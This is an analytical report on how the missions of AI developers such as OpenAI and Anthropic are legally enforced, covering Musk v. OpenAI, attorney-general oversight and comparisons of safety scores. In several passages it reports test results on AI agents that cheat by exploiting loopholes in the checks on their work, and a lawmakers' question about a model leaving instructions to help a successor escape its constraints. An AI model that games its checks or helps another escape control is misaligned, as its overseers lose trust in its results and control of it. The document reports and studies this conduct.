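A charity's main enforcer is the state attorney general, who can demand documents and compel testimony before filing a lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*. In 2025, OpenAI also needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to agree to its restructuring. They used this leverage to obtain commitments on safety and control, and Delaware secured advance notice of major governance changes, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025). The law firm Benesch, which talked to many of the Democratic attorneys general about their plans, thinks this is unlikely to happen again because the leverage came from OpenAI's unusual structure (*If You Run, I Will Chase*).

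An attorney general has much less power over a developer that was never a charity. Nevada lets its attorney general sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission, but Delaware does not, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. Delaware's attorney general can go to court to protect the OpenAI Foundation's charitable purpose, but not to make Anthropic pursue its public benefit. Nevada's attorney general could have enforced xAI's mission until xAI gave up its benefit corporation status.

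Attorneys general also have to choose their cases, and many must win elections, which gives them a reason to pursue harms that voters notice. The law firm Benesch found that Democratic attorneys general regard child safety as the most important consumer issue in AI. A case about a chatbot that hurt a child is also much clearer than one about a safety committee that approved a model too quickly.

American courts have traditionally left it to attorneys general to enforce the terms of completed charitable gifts. A donor who wants to sue usually has to show that the gift created a trust for a specific purpose, or that the gift agreement reserved a right to enforce its terms. Most donors to a young research laboratory ask for neither. Even if a donor wins, any money the court recovers goes to the charity.

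Directors can vote against a release, demand information from management and, in California, sue fellow directors on a charity's behalf. They are the best informed of the possible enforcers, but most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* connects that episode with the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's idea of "amoral drift", in which market pressure and weak legal limits slowly destroy a company's social purpose. Anthropic's trustees are better protected from that pressure in one respect, because they have no financial stake in the company (Future of Life Institute, 2026), but they can act only through the directors they choose.

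Stockholders in a public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance the three interests. The Delaware Code requires them to own 2% of the company, or only $2 million worth of shares if it is listed. Anthropic is listed and was worth $2.01 trillion when trading began, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Two per cent of that would be about $40 billion, whereas $2 million is about a millionth of the company, and forty people with $50,000 each could bring a case together. OpenAI is unlisted and was worth $1.25 trillion in November, so a plaintiff there needs the full 2%, or about $25 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft own that much, but no ordinary employee does.

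The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which exists to protect Anthropic's mission, may not be able to sue over how the company's directors balance competing interests. It owns one Anthropic share out of billions, and that share has no market price, so under a literal reading of the statute it would not qualify.

A charity that campaigns for AI safety could buy $2 million of Anthropic stock and sue if the board released the faulty model. It would need to buy the stock first, because anyone who sues on a company's behalf must normally have owned shares at the time of the decision. It could sell the shares later, so its main expense would be legal fees. Winning would be harder than qualifying to sue, because Delaware law gives directors wide latitude. At best, the charity could realistically hope for a court to order the board to decide again. Most other stockholders would have no reason to help, since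 their shares would fall if the charity won.

Regulators can act against a developer without owning a stake in it, but they enforce the law, not the developer's mission. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can punish a listed company that misleads investors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, although its powers do not generally extend to charities. Either agency might have a case if a developer promises that outside experts test every model and they don't, but neither would know how to measure whether a developer had kept a promise only to benefit humanity.

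State safety laws are more specific. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. On November 17, 2026, state attorney general Letitia James set up a unit to enforce the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

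These enforcers all need to know what happened inside the company, and the staff usually know first. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential portal that James has opened for workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies. The podcaster Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that staff who object, resign or speak out have achieved a lot with modest effort. Companies fear losing people they can't easily replace, and a protest can work within days rather than the years a law takes.

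Staff can use their power to enforce a developer's mission, but in 2023 OpenAI's staff used it to reverse a decision by the nonprofit's board. Many also own shares, and those who object alone can lose their jobs. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 twenty House Democrats pressed OpenAI about safety researchers it had fired and asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

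### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a donor who also owned a competitor, went furthest in trying to enforce a developer's mission. He gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued OpenAI in 2024, a year after founding xAI, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is property given for a public purpose, and those who hold it may not put it to private use. The court had to decide whether Musk's early exchanges with Altman and Greg Brockman had created such a trust, and whether the two men had breached it when the nonprofit's board gave up sole control of the business (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that Altman and Brockman had kept gains that in fairness belonged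 to the charity. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach.

Musk sought as much as $150 billion, or $134 billion according to some reports, for charity rather than for himself. He also asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and remove Altman from the company and its board. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that he wanted Brockman removed too.

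OpenAI treated the lawsuit as an attack by a competitor. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in 2025, and OpenAI had turned him down. In April 2026 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for anti-competitive behaviour. He warned them that the lawsuit could undermine their agreements with OpenAI, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware*. The warning was reasonable, because a judge who reversed the restructuring would also have undone those agreements. California's office said it was reviewing Kwon's letter.

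**Musk's evidence.** "It's not OK to steal a charity," Musk told the jurors. OpenAI's founding documents give that argument some support. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation rules out private gain and says that its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to safe AI research, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. At the trial, Brockman disclosed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, nearly 800 times what Musk had given. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, testified about their reasons.

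Musk's lawyers also showed the court a list of Altman's stakes, worth more than $2 billion in total, in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Besides Helion, the list included $633 million of the payments company Stripe and $258 million of Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. Altman testified that in late 2022 he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal, but that he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies signed an agreement in 2024. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, called him "proactive and transparent" about his other companies.

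Altman and his lawyers said that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever, and that Musk's donations had no conditions attached. They pointed out that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company if he could control it. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) recounts that in early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake or folding OpenAI into Tesla. Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not want any one person to control AGI.

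This evidence damages Musk's credibility more than it weakens his claim. If OpenAI's assets were in a charitable trust, Musk's willingness to break it in 2018 would not have entitled Altman and Brockman to do so later. But the evidence is relevant to what the parties understood the gifts to be for, and because Musk once proposed a for-profit company himself, he can hardly say that the idea shocked him.

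On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted the finding and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said that substantial evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

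Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because when time ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. In July, International Business Times reported a separate Ninth Circuit appeal by xAI, over a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

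### What the verdict left open

The Decoder found that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. They did not say whether a charitable trust existed, whether Altman and Brockman breached it, or whether anyone enriched themselves unfairly. OpenAI therefore won without a court approving what it did.

The cut-off dates were August 2021 for Musk's first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. By August 2021 OpenAI had set up its capped-profit company, taken $1 billion from Microsoft and begun to sell access to GPT-3, so an attentive donor had plenty of warning. But the nonprofit still had full control and the restructuring was four years away, so if Musk had sued in time, OpenAI could have replied that the charity had lost nothing. A donor can therefore find it hard to challenge a charity that changes its character in small steps, because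 each step looks too minor to sue over until the deadline has passed.

Deadlines for suing are useful, however, because they keep a donor from waiting until the charity's business is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and then using a lawsuit to hurt a competitor. OpenAI accused Musk of doing roughly that.

In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law professors Murray and Andhov (2026) expect an appeals court to consider only a narrow question, such as when a reasonable donor should have realised that OpenAI had changed. They also think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Musk could afford years of litigation and was present at OpenAI's founding, but he still did not get a ruling on the main question.

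The dismissal does not bind the attorneys general. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so that office could in principle still challenge some of what happened in 2019. But it accepted the restructuring in 2025, which would make a challenge awkward now. The office is more likely to sue if OpenAI breaks the promises it made in 2025.

### The other inquiries

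Several officials began asking OpenAI questions during the trial or soon after it.

| Who asked | When (2026) | Subject | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Oversight Committee | May 8 | Altman's conflicts of interest | Asked for a briefing by May 22 |
| Ten Republican attorneys general | May 12 | The same conflicts, before OpenAI's listing | Wrote to the SEC, which declined to comment |
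| 42 state attorneys general | June 12 | User safety, personal data and children | Served a subpoena |
| House Democrats | August | 23 questions, mainly about control of its models | Set a deadline of August 24 |
| Twenty House Democrats | October | Whistleblowers and independent oversight | Wrote to Altman |

The House Oversight Committee came closest to the question the jury never reached. Its Republican chair, James Comer, said he wanted to make sure that executives were not using charitable donations to raise the value of companies they partly owned. In a letter, he asked for the records of an audit committee that OpenAI's board had created to examine such conflicts, and whose findings the board never disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026). Those records would help anyone trying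 to judge the board. But Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, as Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* points out, and he sent the letter during Musk's trial.

The ten Republican attorneys general were worried about investors. They complained in their letter that because Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, his own finances depend little on the company's performance. A defender of the mission might find that reassuring. More scrutiny of a developer does not necessarily protect its mission, since officials may want the company to serve its stockholders better.

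The largest inquiry is about consumers. It began days after OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the subpoena covers advertising, health data, minors and older users, and models' tendency to flatter people. The reported topics do not include OpenAI's charitable mission. The FTC has a similar focus. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions, in a study meant to gather information rather than punish anyone.

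In their August letter, Democrats asked OpenAI, among other things, whether one of its models had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. They could not put AI executives under oath unless the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, agreed, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. That changes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House and its committees' subpoena power. OpenAI could treat the August letter as a request, but it would have to take the same questions more seriously if they came from a committee chair.

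### Whether others will copy OpenAI

In December 2024 Meta asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI's conversion. It warned that approval would encourage start-ups to operate as tax-advantaged charities until they were ready to make a profit. Meta competes with OpenAI, but the concern is reasonable. A new laboratory could use a public mission to attract idealistic researchers and tax-deductible donations, then turn the results into a business.

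OpenAI's experience makes this look like a bad deal for donors and a mixed one for founders. Musk got no shares for his $38 million, while Brockman ended up with billions. But OpenAI had to let the charity keep about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion in October 2025, or nearly a thousand times the $137 million in cash its donors gave. That comparison overstates what the charity cost, because investors who had supplied the same money might have wanted a similar share. A founder would probably be more put off by what came with the charity, including a year of supervision by two attorneys general, a public campaign by former employees and a trial.

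The well-known developers founded or listed since 2023 have not followed the path Meta feared. xAI began as a benefit corporation and became an ordinary company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, set up Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 as a public benefit corporation. Anthropic was never a charity, and it listed as a public benefit corporation with a trust attached. LawZero is a nonprofit, but it has shown no sign of wanting to become a business. The group is small, and OpenAI finished its restructuring only in October 2025, so imitators may still appear.

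Founders seem to have learned to avoid charitable status from the start, which would prevent the abuse that Meta described but leave attorneys general with less to enforce. A founder who chooses a public benefit corporation in Delaware can advertise a mission without giving any official the right to sue over it. Listed public benefit corporations were rare and small before Anthropic. The examples in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* are the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva. None has a mission whose neglect could endanger large numbers of strangers.

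States could change this by giving their attorneys general the power that Nevada's has. Delaware would risk losing companies, as it did when SpaceX moved to Texas. Whitehead observes that states already compete for large companies by offering directors stronger legal protection. An elected attorney general could also use the power against a developer for political reasons.

In early 2025 the California legislator Diane Papan introduced AB 501, a bill that would have blocked conversions like OpenAI's. That April she replaced its text with provisions about liens on aircraft. If the original bill had become law in time, the attorneys general would not have had to bargain, but it might also have discouraged founders from choosing to organize as a charity at all.

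The terms the attorneys general negotiated may not last either. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes to the October 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to go public at a good price. If the officials agreed, other developers would learn that a founder can renegotiate a mission when investors object.

Donors can protect themselves without a new law. A gift agreement could give the donor an express right to sue and require the charity to hand the money to another charity if it gave up control of its technology. It could also let the donor pay in yearly instalments, each conditional on the charity still having control. With such a contract, Musk would not have needed to argue about what emails meant. Gift agreements are usually private, so outsiders can't tell how many donors have asked for these terms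 since the trial. A laboratory with several willing donors might take money from whichever donor sets the fewest conditions.

### Enforcement after a listing

Maroussia Lévesque's *Coming Soon* (2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, concludes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up resolving conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken their missions further. But a listing also creates new ways to hold a company to its commitments, and the report's summary names two that civil society groups can use: shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies.

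Securities law has advantages over the law on public benefit corporations. Investors who lost money because a listed company misled them can sue without owning $2 million of stock, and the company may have to pay damages. Suppose a developer tells the market that a safety committee reviews every model before release, and a pension fund buys 100,000 shares at $83. Reporters then reveal that the developer released a faulty model the committee never saw, and the shares fall by 10%. The fund has lost $830,000 and can point to a specific false statement. Managers who expect such lawsuits have a reason to make sure their statements about safety are true.

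This approach is weak because it enforces honesty rather than the mission. A developer could lawfully release the same model if it had told investors that it sometimes skips the review. Any damages would go to stockholders, not the hospitals. Courts also tend to dismiss vague promises as talk that no sensible investor relies on, and the safest response for a company's lawyers is to promise less.

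Shareholder activism costs less than a lawsuit. Activists can question directors at the annual meeting, propose resolutions and publicise the results. They can't outvote Anthropic's founders or choose OpenAI's directors, but a resolution backed by most outside investors would embarrass a board. It is less certain that those investors would back one, because people who buy a developer's shares mostly want the price to rise. Activists would win the most support for proposals that also protect the share price, such as independent testing to prevent a scandal, and the least for the most important proposals, such as a long delay.

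Civil society groups have so far achieved more by petitioning officials than by buying shares. The coalitions that wrote to the attorneys general in 2025 helped keep the nonprofit in control of OpenAI, even though they had no standing to sue. Their petitions worked because the attorneys general already had authority over the nonprofit as a charity. The same campaign against Anthropic, which is not a charity, could have called on less official authority.

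More precise missions would be easier for all these enforcers to enforce. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* urged OpenAI to define in its new company's charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Because the charter is a public document, these commitments would be visible and lasting. A definition written in 2025 might not fit the models of 2030, but the charter could set procedural rules instead. For example, it could bar the company from releasing a model until testers who report to the safety committee have examined it. A developer's lawyers might advise against such a rule because a court could easily tell whether the company had followed it.

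## Whether legal form changes how developers behave

Even an enforceable mission matters little if developers that have one behave the same as developers that don't. Lévesque looked for a difference by comparing the business structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' conduct. OpenAI has changed its legal form twice, so it can be compared with its own past as well as with its rivals.

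All three started from the belief that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but she concludes that in practice they come to behave alike and put money first when it conflicts with the mission. Her main explanation is that AI costs so much that developers have to keep satisfying whoever funds them. This explanation fits Google less well, because Google can pay for AI out of its advertising profits.

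Lévesque's conclusion is a useful corrective to the companies' promises, but convergence of this kind would not rule out an effect of legal form. Suppose two developers both release a faulty model under financial pressure, one after a month of repairs and the other after a day. Both have put money ahead of the mission, but hospitals would be much safer using the first developer's model. Detecting such differences of degree requires scoring developers on a common scale.

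### Scoring developers alike

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which explains how they will find and handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "may consider". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A developer that copied the best practice of every other developer would have scored 54%.

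The two developers with a mission lock scored highest overall, mostly because of their scores on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Anthropic scored 49% on that part, OpenAI 35% and Google 12%. On analysing risks, Anthropic and Google both scored 21%. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if founders who care about governance write more about it, whatever effect that has on their engineers.

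The frameworks are also only promises. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is also meant to cover conduct. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using public evidence up to June 3, 2026 and survey answers from five of the companies. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta, xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers scored lower, and no developer earned better than a C+.

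If legal form had nothing to do with the scores, the two developers with a mission lock would have a 1 in 36 chance of taking the top two places. Among the five American developers alone, the chance would be 1 in 10, which makes the result much weaker evidence. Company structure is also one of the index's 37 indicators, so the scores partly reflect some of the arrangements whose effect is in question. Without the governance area, the letter grades in the other five areas average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google. Anthropic keeps a modest lead, but OpenAI, which a charity controls, scores about the same as Google, which has no mission lock.

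Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, measures the models themselves. One test records how often an AI agent cheats, for example by exploiting a loophole in how its work is checked instead of doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The table shows these rates beside the other two measures.

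| Developer | Mission lock | Framework score (December 2025) | Safety Index (July 2026) | Cheating rate (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google | No | 20% | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon); 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | No | 16% | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Google built both Gemini models under the same owners, directors and charter, so legal form can't explain why their cheating rates differ by almost 55 percentage points. Google's better model is within four points of Anthropic's. Gray Swan's explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is that models often learn to cheat in training, when a developer rewards them for passing a check. A company's structure could influence how carefully its engineers design those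 checks, but only very indirectly.

OpenAI's first place also calls for caution because Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, is a founder and the chief scientist of Gray Swan. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a conflict-of-interest policy, so his two roles don't prove bias. But a second test produced a different ranking. In October 2026 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta, an ordinary company whose founder controls the votes, came second at 39%, followed by Gemini at 75% and Grok at 78%. The Center tested older models on different tasks, which may account for some of the disagreement.

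### What developers gave up, and what they took back

Developers earn their scores mostly for things that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a document, so a better test of a mission is whether the developer has ever given something up for it.

Anthropic is the clearest exception to Lévesque's rule that money always wins. In February 2026 it gave up a Pentagon contract rather than let the military use its model without restriction. Ramos's *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* describes how the company insisted on safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. The government's retaliation threatened far more, but Anthropic didn't back down.

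It was a narrow stand, however. In June a reporter asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an attack on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

In April 2026, Anthropic also declined to release Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, to the general public. It released a successor with more safeguards in June. The delay presumably cost some sales, though it also drew attention to how powerful the model was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that Anthropic had left out details outsiders would need to verify its account, according to the institute's *Related Press*.

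OpenAI has had delays too, including the two that its safety committee formally requested. In July 2025 Sam Altman also postponed the gpt-oss models for further safety tests, but OpenAI was giving those models away, so a delay of a few weeks can't have cost it much revenue. No public case at OpenAI compares with Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon.

Google has passed up business opportunities without a legal mission requiring it to. In 2018 it withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to classify drone video, after press coverage and staff protests. It was also slow to release a chatbot. In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told employees that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Concern for reputation is an ordinary business reason for caution, and for a time it held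 back Google's chatbot more effectively than OpenAI's nonprofit board held back ChatGPT.

Google abandoned both restraints. It rushed out its own chatbot after ChatGPT succeeded, and it later dropped its ban on military uses. Boston 25 News observes that the motto "Don't Be Evil", which appeared in Google's 2004 prospectus, had no legal force. The other two developers had stronger legal commitments but also retreated. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once ruled out military work and reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits, including in its dealings with the Pentagon.

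The most telling retreat concerns the promise to stop. Earlier safety frameworks committed developers to pause if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. In the index, the reviewers found that all four companies had weakened or dropped this promise:

- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause alone with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. It made this change in the same month that it refused the Pentagon.
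- OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and its leaders can overrule the group that advises them on safety.
- Google DeepMind in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also retreated from its commitment to pause.

If three developers' systems reached a dangerous level of ability in the same month, each developer would have stopped under the old promises. Conditional promises let each carry on because the other two are still working, even if all three would prefer to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, says that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system wearing away before governments have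 built a lasting replacement.

Anthropic has a serious argument that its weaker promise could serve its mission, because it believes a careful developer has to keep up with careless ones. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they would support a pause if other leading developers joined in. But the weaker promise also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell which reason decided the matter, so the retreat doesn't prove that its motives were either commercial or good. Two developers with a mission lock and two without one ended up with nearly the same position. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had done particular harm because it weakened everyone else's frameworks.

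Of the nine developers, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblower policy, which fits the idea that mission-bound companies are more open to dissent. But the reviewers found that OpenAI's record did not match its policy. In the autumn of 2026, the company fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. Wiblin reports that OpenAI gave each of them different, weak reasons and later alleged a more serious breach of trust without explaining it.

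A developer's public statements are an even poorer guide to its behavior. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted the words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. Mentions of "safe" and related words rose from 384 in 2023 to 687 in 2024, the year the company closed two of its safety teams. The counts partly reflect how much OpenAI published, but they provide no evidence that talking more about safety goes with spending more on it.

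Both OpenAI and Anthropic had security incidents in 2026. Comparing how many each had would be misleading, because developers decide how hard to look for incidents and how much to disclose.

### Why a few companies cannot settle it

Anthropic does somewhat better than Google on most of these measures. Its legal form may be the reason, but its form and its conduct could also both result from who started it. Its seven founders left OpenAI together because they worried about safety, and they would probably have run a more careful company than most under any charter. People who care about a mission are also the most likely to write it into their company's charter.

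The developers also differ in age and products. Google was 20 years old and had a famous search engine to protect when it first published AI principles. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may pay extra for a model that doesn't cheat. xAI is young and has one dominant owner. With nine developers and at least four differences between them, almost any pattern in the scores has several possible explanations.

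Comparing one company before and after it changed legal form would remove some of these differences, but the timing of the changes has made this difficult. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C between the December 2025 and July 2026 indexes, but it had restructured before both were published. xAI gave up its benefit corporation status months before the institute published its first index.

A proper test would need hundreds of organisations that do similar work under different legal forms, preferably including some that switch forms. No such group of AI developers exists, but there is one in American health care.

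### Hospitals and nursing homes

In 2002 P. J. Devereaux and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that compared death rates in private for-profit and nonprofit hospitals, adjusting for differences between their patients. The studies covered 38 million patients, and to avoid bias the researchers chose which ones to include without seeing their results. Adults were 2% more likely to die in a for-profit hospital, with a plausible range of 0.3% to 3.8%. If 50 of every 1,000 patients died in a nonprofit hospital, about 51 would die in a for-profit one. A single study of newborns found a larger difference, of nearly 10%.

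The evidence on nursing homes is similar. Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies in 2009. In 40 of them every statistically significant result favoured nonprofit homes, and in three every such result favoured for-profit homes. The rest had mixed results. Nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure sores, which good nursing usually prevents. The differences in the use of physical restraints and in failed inspections were too small to rule out chance.

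Nobody assigned these patients to homes at random, so healthier people may have chosen nonprofits. In 2013 David Grabowski and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing patients who lived closer to a nonprofit home with those who lived closer to a for-profit one. Families tend to pick a nearby home, and whether the nearest one is a nonprofit has little to do with how ill the patient is. They found that nonprofit homes sent fewer patients back to hospital within 30 days and that their patients recovered more mobility. This is much better evidence that nonprofit form, or something that comes with it, improves care.

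The evidence from hospitals that changed legal form is less encouraging. Karen Joynt and colleagues (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the hospitals that converted and by 0.4 points at the others, but death rates changed by about the same amount in both groups. A change of legal form may do little on its own, or the hospitals willing to convert may already have been run like businesses.

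The economist Mark Duggan found the strongest evidence against the nonprofit form. Around 1990 California began to pay hospitals extra for treating large numbers of poor patients, most of whom had until then been treated in public hospitals. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), Duggan showed that private nonprofit hospitals responded by taking the most profitable of these patients from public hospitals, just as readily as for-profit hospitals did. The extra money did not measurably improve the health of the poor.

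Duggan's and Devereaux's results can be reconciled because they concern different things. Duggan measured which patients hospitals seek, and a nonprofit that needs money has a strong reason to seek profitable ones. Devereaux and Comondore measured the quality of care, which patients can't easily judge. Under the theory of contract failure, the nonprofit form should improve such hidden quality but need not weaken the desire for revenue. A nonprofit AI developer might therefore pursue the same big contracts as its rivals but test its models a little more carefully.

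Duggan studied the same Californian payments again in 2002 and found that nonprofit hospitals with many for-profit competitors nearby had responded more strongly than those with few. If this carries over to AI, it is a bad sign, because every frontier developer competes with ordinary companies.

For-profit owners also differ from one another. Atul Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which typically borrow heavily and aim to sell within a few years. Using distance much as Grabowski did, they estimated that private equity ownership raised the death rate of short-stay patients by 11%. That is several times the gap between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals, although the patients and methods differ. Pressure from owners for cash may matter more than whether an organisation has owners at all. If so, an AI developer's debts and spending commitments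 are at least as worrying as the lack of a controlling charity.

Some features of health care carry over to AI quite well. Buyers can't see the quality they most need, nonprofits and companies sell similar services, and managers know more than anyone who oversees them. Other features don't carry over:

- Nonprofit hospitals are bound by the nondistribution constraint, and their staff own no shares. No frontier developer is now in that position, so these studies test a stricter form than either OpenAI or Anthropic has.
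- Poor care harms the patient, whose family may complain or sue. A dangerous model may harm people who never used it.
- Inspectors visit hospitals and nursing homes and can close them, which limits how bad any of them can become. AI developers face much weaker supervision.
- A hospital makes the same kinds of decision thousands of times a year, so small differences in care show up in its death rate. A developer might decide only once whether to release a catastrophic model.

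The last difference limits what we can learn from averages. Researchers needed data on millions of patients to detect a 2% difference. Even if a legal form makes staff slightly more careful every day, it may not keep them careful in the one week when a competitor is about to release first.

### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations control many large Danish companies, which are a closer match for OpenAI. One is the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose foundation holds about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. Steen Thomsen and colleagues (2018) found that companies with such owners replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than others. Those habits would be useful in an AI developer, which needs to be able to absorb a three-month delay without running out of money. But a foundation that is willing to wait ten years for a larger profit is not necessarily willing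 to give up profit.

US insulin prices are a better test of sacrifice, because high prices harmed patients who could not afford the drug. Novo Nordisk and two ordinary companies, Eli Lilly and Sanofi, sold most of America's insulin. Investigators for the US Senate's finance committee reported in 2021 that Novo Nordisk and Sanofi had raised prices in close step for years. Eli Lilly was the first to cut prices, by 70%, in March 2023. Novo Nordisk announced cuts of up to 75% about two weeks later, and Sanofi followed within days with a cut of 78%. A change in the rules for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, was about to make high list prices expensive for all three. One product proves little about foundation ownership in general, but in this case the law changed the companies' conduct, and Novo Nordisk's foundation ownership apparently made no difference.

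How a foundation organises its control may also matter. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared Danish foundations by how separate they were from their companies, measured partly by how many directors sat on both boards. Companies did better financially when the foundation was more separate, possibly because the foundation's directors could then judge managers as an outside owner would. Hansmann and Thomsen measured profits, not safety, but the reasoning seems to apply more strongly to OpenAI, where the two boards largely overlap and the foundation may have to tell the company to stop.

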